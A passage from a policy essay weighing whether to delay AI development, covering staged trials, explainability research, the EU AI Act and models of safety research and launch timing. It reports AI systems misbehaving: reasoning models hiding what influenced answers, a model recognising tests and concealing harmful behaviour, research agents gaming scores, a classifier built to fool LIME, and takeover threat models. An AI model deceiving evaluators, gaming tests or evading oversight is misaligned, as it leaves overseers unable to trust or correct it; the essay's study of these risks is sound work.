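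Staged trials are an alternative to delaying release or adoption, but not to pausing training, because developers have to train a system before anyone can test it. Trials also require a regulator who can interpret the results and withdraw a system that fails. *Radical Optionality* argues for building that kind of governance capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI. A country without this capacity belongs in the irreversible rows of the example's table, even if the technology itself would be easy to remove.

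### Which harms a trial can catch

Gans thinks that testing before release works best when laboratory conditions match those outside, as they largely do for drugs and building materials. AI is harder to test because people change their behavior in response to it. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot makes it easier to cheat on school assessments and demotivates students, but miss the personal tutoring that helps them in the long run. Tests can also miss harms, since a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. These arguments are plausible, but he doesn't document cases.

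A trial with a limited number of real users can catch some of what a laboratory misses. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of people, who soon found that long conversations could go badly wrong. In one, the chatbot sent messages declaring love for a New York Times columnist and urging him to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. The problem arose between one user and one chatbot, so a small number of users was enough to find it.

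Other effects depend on what a large part of the population does. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar websites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Programmers may well have gotten faster answers from ChatGPT, but a private chat leaves nothing for other programmers to read. It also leaves nothing for later models to learn from, a problem Gans raises for writing in general.

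If a few thousand programmers had tried ChatGPT first, Stack Overflow would have looked much the same, since millions of others would have kept posting. Researchers might have predicted the site's decline by checking whether the testers posted less, but only if they had thought to look. A trial is better at measuring harms people already suspect than at finding ones nobody has imagined.

Some harms take time to appear, however many people use the technology. If children who rely on AI from the age of 6 write badly at 16, it will take ten years to find out, whether a few schools adopt it or all of them do. Rapid adoption would expose a whole generation before the results were known, while waiting without any use would teach little. The speed limit would allow a small early trial followed by a long wait, which would expose far fewer children than rapid adoption and teach more than waiting alone.

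People might have no chance to learn from the most feared harms, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't fit these harms well, since it assumes that people survive the disaster and can use what they learn from it. A limited trial doesn't help much either, because it is safe only if a small amount of use can't do much harm. An AI system that people could not shut down might do all its damage from a single laboratory. If the one-tenth trial in the example could cause the full harm of 50, its value would drop from 6.8 to −6.7.

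People have to learn about a danger like that without using the dangerous system, for example through experiments on weaker models or research into how models work. The worse the harm, the more reliable that research must be. With a harm of 50, finding nothing wrong justifies adoption in the second period as long as researchers would have detected a real danger more than 42 percent of the time. With a harm of 500, they would have to detect it more than 95 percent of the time.

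## Whether extra time would make AI explainable

A delay would give researchers more time to study how AI models work, and its supporters hope this research would make AI explainable. Whether the research succeeds would depend on who needs the explanation, because people use "explainable AI" for at least three different goals.

### What would count as success

BEUC, a European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation of an AI decision must enable people to challenge that decision. When a bank refuses someone a loan, for example, its explanation meets this standard if the applicant can use it to find a mistake, such as counting a debt she has already repaid, and if correcting the mistake affects the decision as the explanation implied.

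A regulator wants documents that describe what the system is for, how accurate it is and which people it serves badly. The documents are adequate if an outside inspector can repeat the tests and get the same results. Neither the applicant nor the regulator has to look inside the model.

Researchers want to read a model's internal computation. They succeed if they can predict what the model will do in an untested situation, or find a fault that someone else has hidden in it. This is much harder than testing outward behavior, but it matters most for the fear that a model might deceive its testers, since a deceptive model could pass any behavioral test.

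### Models that people can read directly

Some models, like the points formula for loan applicants, are simple enough to need no separate explanation. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using them in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. By her account, it could draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner kept the formula secret.

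Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search similar records for a short list of rules. The resulting model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check its prediction by hand.

She also objected on logical grounds to explaining a complicated model after it is built. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. A simpler explanation has to be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell whether it is wrong in her own case.

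Rudin's argument is strongest for records that fit in a table, with columns such as age and income. Simple models could therefore make many loan and bail decisions explainable today, but they don't help much with frontier models.

### Explanations produced afterwards

Other methods leave the complicated model in place and question it from outside. A widely used one, LIME, dates from 2016. For the refused loan, it works like this:

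1. The software makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one and a smaller debt in another.
2. It runs every copy through the bank's model and records the answers.
3. It fits a simple formula to those answers, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the real application.
4. The items with the largest weights in the formula become the stated reasons for the refusal.

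Another method searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The bank might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if her debt had been $3,000 lower. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the lower figure. But several changes might reverse the decision, and the bank could mention only the least embarrassing one.

LIME's explanations can also be false. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that classified real defendants by race alone. The model detected the artificial copies that LIME creates and classified those by an irrelevant feature, so LIME reported that feature as the main reason for the model's decisions. A company could hide discrimination the same way. The remedy is to let inspectors test the model themselves, which requires legal powers more than new research.

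Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an accurate account of the reasoning should have included it. The hint appeared in the written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

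Both models are now old, and a model's written reasoning may reveal more when a calculation is too long to do without writing down the steps. But the problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that its newest model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Tracing features and circuits

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on the model's own account. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes how they first looked for meaning in single neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. A few neurons had a clear meaning, such as one in an image model that responded to cars. But most neurons in language models responded to many unrelated words and ideas, because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons and has to mix them together.

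To separate the concepts, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It has to rebuild the model's internal state from a few items on a very long list. After training, many of these items, which researchers call features, correspond to something a person can recognize, such as music that expresses discontent. Researchers can turn a feature up or down to check what it does. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

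Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million would be at most about 3 percent of the total.

Features work together in circuits. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". Researchers want explanations like this, in which they can test each causal step by interfering with it. When Amodei wrote, they had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

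In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the ideas that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. They construct and use it in four steps:

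1. Take the model's internal state partway through its computation, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each number would affect the model's final internal state, both at that point in the text and at every later point.
3. Average these effects over 1,000 sample texts. The result is a grid of numbers, *J*, for that stage of the computation.
4. Multiply any new internal state by *J* and apply the model's own last step, which turns numbers into a score for each word in its vocabulary.

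The highest-scoring words are the ones this internal state tends to make the model output. Averaging over many texts separates an idea the model could write about in general from a word that happens to come next in one sentence.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although neither number appeared in its output. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

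The researchers repeated the replacement for many concepts. They split each concept's internal pattern into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the pattern's variation. Replacing the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 5 percent. The lens therefore captures most of what determines the model's reports about its own thoughts.

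The lens doesn't capture everything that determines the model's behavior. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked which part of speech came next. The model had used a fact about the text that the lens missed. A language model that assessed loans might also use an applicant's neighborhood without the lens showing it, so a reading that showed no sign of the neighborhood wouldn't prove that the decision was fair.

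The lens also picked up signs of bad behavior. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared inside a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" showed that a model had recognized that it was being tested, and removing those ideas could bring out harmful behavior it had otherwise hidden. These results are promising, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with the first model, and finding a problem is harder when inspectors don't know what to look for.

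The research also led to a training method. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the ideas this training had added to its internal state. So at least once, learning how a model works has given researchers a way to improve it, as the case for delay assumes. This doesn't show how much such improvements would reduce the danger from later models.

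### Amodei's target

Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of October 2026, that left the company roughly three months if "by 2027" means the start of the year, or fifteen if it means the end.

The results so far fall well short of the goal. Researchers can read some of a model's concepts, trace some of its steps and find signs of some faults. To claim that they can detect most problems, they would need to measure their detection rate on many kinds of fault, including ones they hadn't been told about. Amodei describes one such test, in which a "red team" gave a model a hidden flaw and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. But finding one planted flaw doesn't establish a general detection rate, and other methods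 also contributed.

Amodei was more cautious about his larger ambition, a kind of brain scan that would reliably diagnose even very advanced AI. He bet that the field would develop one within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, the scan will arrive three to nine years after the systems for which it is most needed.

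He proposed to narrow the gap by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so that the United States and its allies could use a lead of one or two years to work on interpretability. He thought even a lead that short could determine whether the scan worked in time. By his own timeline, the delay would be too short unless the scan arrived earlier than he expected or powerful AI arrived later, though a partly working scan might still prevent some disasters.

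Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubts that the scan would ever be reliable enough. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he disputes a view he once held, that such research is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Anthropic's results illustrate the difficulty. If researchers have identified 3 percent of a model's concepts and found no deceptive ones, they still know little about the other 97 percent. More time would raise the percentage, but nobody knows whether it would rise far enough for researchers to trust a scan that finds no deceptive concepts.

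### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains explainability duties. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the organizations using them can interpret the results. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them.

| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to explain | The system's maker | The organization that used it to make a decision |
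| To whom | The organization using it | The person affected |
| What they must provide | A design whose output users can interpret, and instructions covering accuracy, known risks and limits | The AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| Applies from | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2026 |

Neither article requires anyone to trace a model's features or circuits. A maker must describe its system's ability to provide information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the ways to meet several parts of Article 13, so existing methods may be enough for much of that article. In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to make companies scan their models, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require.

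Article 86 may also add less than it seems to, because the EU's data protection law may already contain a right to explanation. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, makes this point but argues that the new right is still likely to be useful, partly because its wording is more explicit.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed part of the EU's AI Act. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties of the companies that make and use them. This includes Article 13, which is in the second section. The delay is 16 months for uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and 12 months for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

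Article 86, in Chapter IX, still applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the right to an explanation it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. It is therefore unclear whether a person refused a loan in the autumn of 2026 can already use that right.

The postponement also affects which systems the rules will cover after the new dates. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the rules apply stays exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, and later copies of the same model are exempt too. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to sell credit-scoring software that Article 13 may never cover. Read literally, the exemption applies to the whole Act, including the right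 to explanation. Early products can thus become entrenched for legal reasons, even if the software would be easy to replace.

The EU delayed its rules while companies went on developing and selling AI, which is the opposite of what supporters of delaying AI development want. It attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member countries being slow to set up enforcement authorities. It didn't cite a lack of interpretability research.

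A supporter of delay can fairly say that two years of preparation weren't enough and that the technology should have waited for the rules. But a pause in training frontier models would have done little for a loan applicant, because banks can already use models simple enough for people to understand. She is waiting for standards and inspectors, and governments could have funded more of both without stopping anyone's research. The same amendment did strengthen EU enforcement in one respect, by giving the AI Office the power to order companies under its supervision to explain their systems and provide access to them.

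### Whether time is what is missing

The case for more time is stronger for the internal workings of frontier models. Researchers have to map each new model separately, because the same position in another model's list of numbers can mean something entirely different. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about nine months before they published. By the time outsiders can study a result, the companies have usually moved on to newer models.

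A new model design could also make an old tool useless. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in steps no human could read, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself. Gurnee and colleagues developed their lens on models that pass information through each layer once per word, so researchers might have to adapt it for models that loop.

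Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning readable. Such a standard would guide the design of new models and could protect existing tools without stopping capability work.

Repeating the measurements on a new model can be fairly easy, though. The lens needs only about 1,000 sample texts, and Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results on two other Claude models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download. Finding out what the readings miss and whether to trust them takes longer, and researchers may have to repeat much of that work for each model.

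The main argument against waiting is that better AI makes better research tools. Anthropic found features and used an AI system to label them. A person who spent one minute on each of 30 million features would need about 250 working years, and a billion features would take more than 8,000. Stronger models could also plan experiments and trace circuits that people now trace by hand.

A pause in training would leave researchers with the models they already have, so they would lose only the improvements that newer models would bring. A two-year pause would help a great deal if existing models already label features accurately, but if they often mislabel the subtle features that matter for deception, researchers might spend those two years producing an enormous and unreliable catalog.

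Stronger models may also be easier to interpret in some ways. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about something while copying unrelated text, the idea tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. Researchers who studied only small models could miss such patterns or wrongly conclude that a method doesn't work. But larger models also contain more to interpret, and a model that controls its thoughts better might also be better at hiding them.

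The formula for the missing power grid also applies here, with *f* now standing for the fraction by which interpretability research slows when new models stop arriving. Closing a three-year gap, the low end of the range implied by Amodei's dates, would take a three-year delay if *f* is 0 and a six-year delay if *f* is one half. More researchers could also narrow the gap. Amodei complained that interpretability received less attention than new models and urged other companies to spend more on it, so part of the gap may be due to a lack of people and money rather than time.

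An extended version of the red-team exercise could help separate these explanations. One group would plant the same faults in several generations of models and leave some models without faults to count false alarms. Other teams would search for the faults with different amounts of time, staff and AI assistance.

If teams using the same AI assistant found many more faults after a year than after a month, that would support the case for a delay. If they improved only when they got a stronger assistant, a pause in training would hold them back. If a method developed on one generation of models found as many faults in the next with little extra work, what researchers learned during a pause would probably still be useful afterwards.

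## How productive safety research must be for a delay to pay

A one-year delay improves safety a lot if a year of safety research halves the danger from later models. If the research lowers the danger by only 1 percent, the delay does almost no good and may do harm, because people keep running today's models while they wait.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans, mentioned in earlier sections), calls this rate "safety productivity." Gan writes that nobody has measured it in terms of the risk removed, but his model shows how high it would have to be for a delay to be worthwhile.

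### The model

Gan follows an AI lab from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering to the point where it beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. The catastrophe he considers is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The lab's supply of compute, meaning chips and the data centers and electricity to run them, grows over time. At full speed, without regulation, the lab uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research, which produces stronger models, and 5 percent for safety research. It then takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second.

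The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is capability, which rises from 0 to 1, and *F*′ is the speed at which it rises. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge.

The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger of operating a model of capability *F* for a month. The model could turn against its developers at any time, so this danger accumulates for as long as the model runs. The second term is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose behavior nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. A lab that advances half as fast faces half of this danger each month, but for twice as many months.

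Safety knowledge shrinks both dangers in the same proportion. Each time *S* grows by 0.69, the hazard halves. The monthly growth of *S* is

*a* × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/0.05))

where *s* is the share of compute in safety research and *a* is safety productivity, with 1 as the value Gan assumes. At that value and the usual 5 percent share, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Returns diminish quickly. A lab that moves all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, learns only 2.74 times as fast.

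### How slowing down can add to the danger

Suppose a lab learns nothing from its safety research. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that operating the current model carries a hazard of 0.02 a month and advancing to the next one adds 0.10. A lab that operates the current model for three months before advancing faces a total hazard of 0.16. If it waits six months, the total is 0.22, because it operates the current model for longer and then takes the same step.

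The same thing happens in Gan's scenario if the lab cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which extends the 18 months to 30. If the safety research is useless, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 percent to about 80 percent.

A full pause removes the danger of advancing while it lasts, but the current model keeps running. It lowers the total risk if

*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is the monthly growth of safety knowledge, *A* is the total hazard still to come and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. The left side is the future danger that a month's research removes, and the right side is the danger the lab runs in the meantime. At the start, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.00235, so *m* has to exceed only 0.0017, about 2 percent of what Gan assumes. As capability rises, the current model becomes more dangerous to run and less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

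The table applies his formulas to later dates. It keeps the 75 percent risk at full speed and the 5 percent safety share, and assumes the lab resumes at its old pace.

| Month in which the pause begins | Lowest productivity at which it reduces risk (assumed value = 100%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 6 | 4% |
| 12 | 17% |
| 15 | 57% |
| 17 | 320% |

So an early pause reduces risk even if safety research is weak, but a pause near the end can increase it despite good research.

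This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the source of most of Gan's inputs. The group, which forecasts AI development, cares most about slowing down late, when smarter AI systems could do more of the safety research. Gan tests a version of this idea in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what the lab learns early stops being useful. The best time to start a one-year pause then moves from the beginning to the tenth month, but waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30 percent to 27 percent.

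Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous it is to keep the latest model running. The AI Futures Project would have a lab withdraw a model it caught misbehaving. In Gan's analysis, the lab cannot do this, so he may overstate the danger of a late pause.

Growing compute also complicates the comparison. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 70 percent even if the lab learns nothing, because the lab resumes with four times the compute and moves faster through the levels at which models are most dangerous to run. This benefit depends on his assumption that a rushed step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If that is wrong, rushing could add risk.

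### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator may want to guarantee more than a reduction in risk. Gan considers two possible promises. A risk ceiling caps the hazard in every month, and a development deadline limits how late any level of capability may arrive. The deadline represents the threat that a rival will catch up.

The AI Futures Project gives a limit of 1 percent risk per company per month as an example, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan uses a 12-month deadline and a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. His calculation has four steps:

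1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, the catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average.)
2. To get under the ceiling, the lab has to halve this hazard about 5.8 times.
3. With all compute in safety research and productivity at the assumed value, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months.
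4. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the 18 months at full speed and 12 months of delay.

The promises are therefore compatible in theory if Gan's assumed productivity is right. If productivity is half as high, the lab needs 34.4 months instead of 17.2 and misses the 30-month deadline. No rule can keep both promises if productivity is below 57% of Gan's assumption (17.2 ÷ 30).

Even 0.57 may not be enough, because a lab that spent all 30 months and all its compute on safety research would never build the final model.

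### Learning first and catching up

Gan finds a plan that works at a productivity of 0.69 or higher. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and holds capability constant. It then follows the original development schedule a year late and puts any spare compute into safety research.

The plan relies on compute doubling every six months. Suppose the lab starts with 100 units of compute and, at full speed, would give 50 of them to capability research. A year later it has 400 units, so the same 50 are only an eighth of the total, and the other 350 are free for safety research. An eighth remains enough throughout because the lab always has four times as much compute as it had a year earlier, when, under the original schedule, it would have used half for capability research. If compute doubled only every two years, capability research would need about 35 percent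 of the total.

At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with about 88 percent at full speed by Gan's formulas if everything else is unchanged. Gan compares the 8 percent with 75 percent, but that is the full-speed risk at the higher productivity he assumes, where the plan leaves a 2 percent risk. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, he can't say whether any plan would keep both promises.

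Under the plan, customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The percentage is low because compute and model quality grow so fast that most of the five-year value comes later. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for the new compute, but Gan assumes that compute grows regardless of what the lab earns.

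If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least the assumed value, a gentler plan achieves the same 8 percent risk. The lab does only safety research for seven and a half months, then reserves about 39 percent of its compute for customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, but about half of the value they would have received in the first two years.

### Four ways to slow a lab

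The AI Futures Project proposes four options. The simplest is a temporary pause during which labs use all their compute to serve customers. Another sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the lab must publish. Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to judge whether a project is really about safety, because a lab gains little from capability research that its competitors can read. A third option would bar labs from using their newest models for AI research, perhaps until the models are nine months old. The last is the risk ceiling, with outside assessors estimating the danger.

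Gan adjusts each option to delay development by one year, and he adds a pause in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety research. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under each rule. At full speed, that chance is 75 percent in every column.

| Rule | Assumed productivity | Half | A quarter | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
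| Pause, capability compute moves to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% | 70% |
| Pause, all compute serves customers | 63% | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 68% | 81% | 87% | 92% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 96% | over 99% | not given |

At the assumed productivity, the risk after a year of delay can range from 16 to 68 percent, depending on how the lab uses the time. Minimum shares are best if safety research works well, but they make matters worse if it achieves nothing.

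The ceiling does badly because Gan's simulated lab doesn't slow down until it reaches the limit. By then its current model is already dangerous, and if research is weak, the lab has to spend many months just below the limit. Under the same ceiling of 0.0492, a lab that spends the first year on safety research runs a 2 percent risk, compared with 65 percent for the lab that waits. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run ceiling the best of its options but concedes that it may reward companies for keeping near-term risk low without encouraging long-term safety research.

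Some of the benefit requires no delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a case in which the lab takes extra safety compute from customers and leaves capability research unchanged. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, and every capability still arrives on its original date. Customers receive 11.5 percent less service over the 18 months.

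He also calculates that customers lose less if the lab takes the compute from capability research and accepts a delay, as long as capability research uses more than about 64 percent of the lab's compute. In one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, which by his reckoning favors slowing capability research.

### How far to trust the numbers

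The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year's lead are all judgment calls. The AI Futures Project offered its risk figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard it will be to make AI safe.

The assumed productivity has an even weaker basis. The AI Futures Project guessed that a regime of outside risk assessments could lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce the whole reduction. But the group expected some of the reduction to come from other measures, such as closer monitoring and withdrawing dangerous models. If a year of research alone lowered the risk only to 60 percent, the same calculation would put productivity at about 0.42 times the assumed value, too low to keep both promises at Gan's ceiling.

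Many people would also reject the 75 percent risk. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys where the median AI researcher says 5 to 10 percent. The limits of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same when he reruns the scenario with lower risks, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent and the ceiling stays at 0.0492, the lower limit falls from 0.57 to about 0.35. If AI is less dangerous, then, less productive research is enough to meet the same ceiling.

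His results also depend on knowledge from early models remaining useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the plan of learning first needs a productivity of 1.07, which is more than he assumes. Researchers already have to repeat much of their interpretability work for each new model, so a loss this large is plausible.

Gan's paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. He assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that the regulator can measure the hazard, and he represents the rival only by a fixed deadline. The structure of the argument is more reliable than the percentages. Safety research has to be much more productive to justify a late pause than an early one, and it has to be very productive when a strict ceiling is combined with a short deadline.

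### Trying to measure safety productivity

According to Gan, Dario Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models. The behaviors included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and inventing facts.

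For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip and received a score. The score was the percentage by which the method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agent could then improve the method or try another. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

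The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the behaviors, and on these the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The humans had up to eight hours each but no chance to test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150 an hour.

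In another trial, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behavior, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

These experiments measure how much a given amount of research improves a test score. They also give a little evidence about whether safety methods carry over to larger models, which matters for Gan's plan. But a 4.7-fold increase in model size is a small step compared with the advance from automated programmer to superhuman expert.

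A regulator can't tell from the experiments how much the hazard fell. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score. If the chance of catastrophe fell in proportion, a 29 percent reduction would be about half a halving. A lab in Gan's scenario needs 5.8 halvings, or a 98 percent reduction. But nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe would fall in proportion. A model could stop flattering its users and remain just as likely to escape human control. The catastrophe might also come from a kind of behavior so rare that no test includes it.

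Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no test. They also expect harder failures to appear only in tasks that last for days, which would slow each experiment. Safety might then improve more slowly than capability, and safety research would become less productive just as the danger rose.

Automating safety research could make it look much more productive than it is if the AI system's mistakes pass unnoticed. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. They could check the work because a test gave the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that mistakes could go unnoticed in research that people have to judge for themselves.

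A regulator needs only good evidence that productivity is at least some level, not an exact figure. In Gan's scenario, showing that it is at least 1, rather than at least 0.69, cuts the five-year cost to customers from 13 to 4.1 percent. But there is no agreed measure yet of even the hazard. The AI Futures Project points out that a recent risk report on frontier companies by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, contains no numerical estimate of the risk.

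## How long a delay is worth its cost

Gan counts the service that customers lose while a lab slows down, but not the people who die waiting for better medicine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), focuses on those deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

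Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. If she waits, a more skillful surgeon may become available, or she may die of the disease first.

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist, while the impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future. He estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

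Suppose the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, and launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone. Launching gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below 97 percent.

This comparison is between averages, so a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years of life each would also pass, with an average of 42 years. The comparison also leaves out the option most supporters of delay want, a later launch at lower risk.

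### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's next model includes the option of delaying the launch. Each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying per year before the launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance per year after a successful one. During the delay, safety research reduces the risk that the launch kills everyone.

Suppose that risk is now 50 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. For the average person, one more year of waiting has three effects:

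- The risk falls from 50 to 45 percent. Five more chances in 100 of living 1,400 years are worth 70 years.
- She has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, which is worth 700 years to her on average. That costs 17.5 years.
- She lives one more ordinary year.

She gains about 53 years by waiting. Once the risk is down to 10 percent, another year of research is worth only 14 years to her, less than the 31.5 she loses from the chance of dying first, so she should stop waiting before then.

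The best moment to launch is when the gain equals the loss. Let *P* be the risk, *g* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after the launch. A successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years, so the balance is

*g* × *P* × (1/*m*₁) + 1 = *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) × (1/*m*₁)

Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *P* gives the rule: launch once *P* has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*g* + *m*₀)

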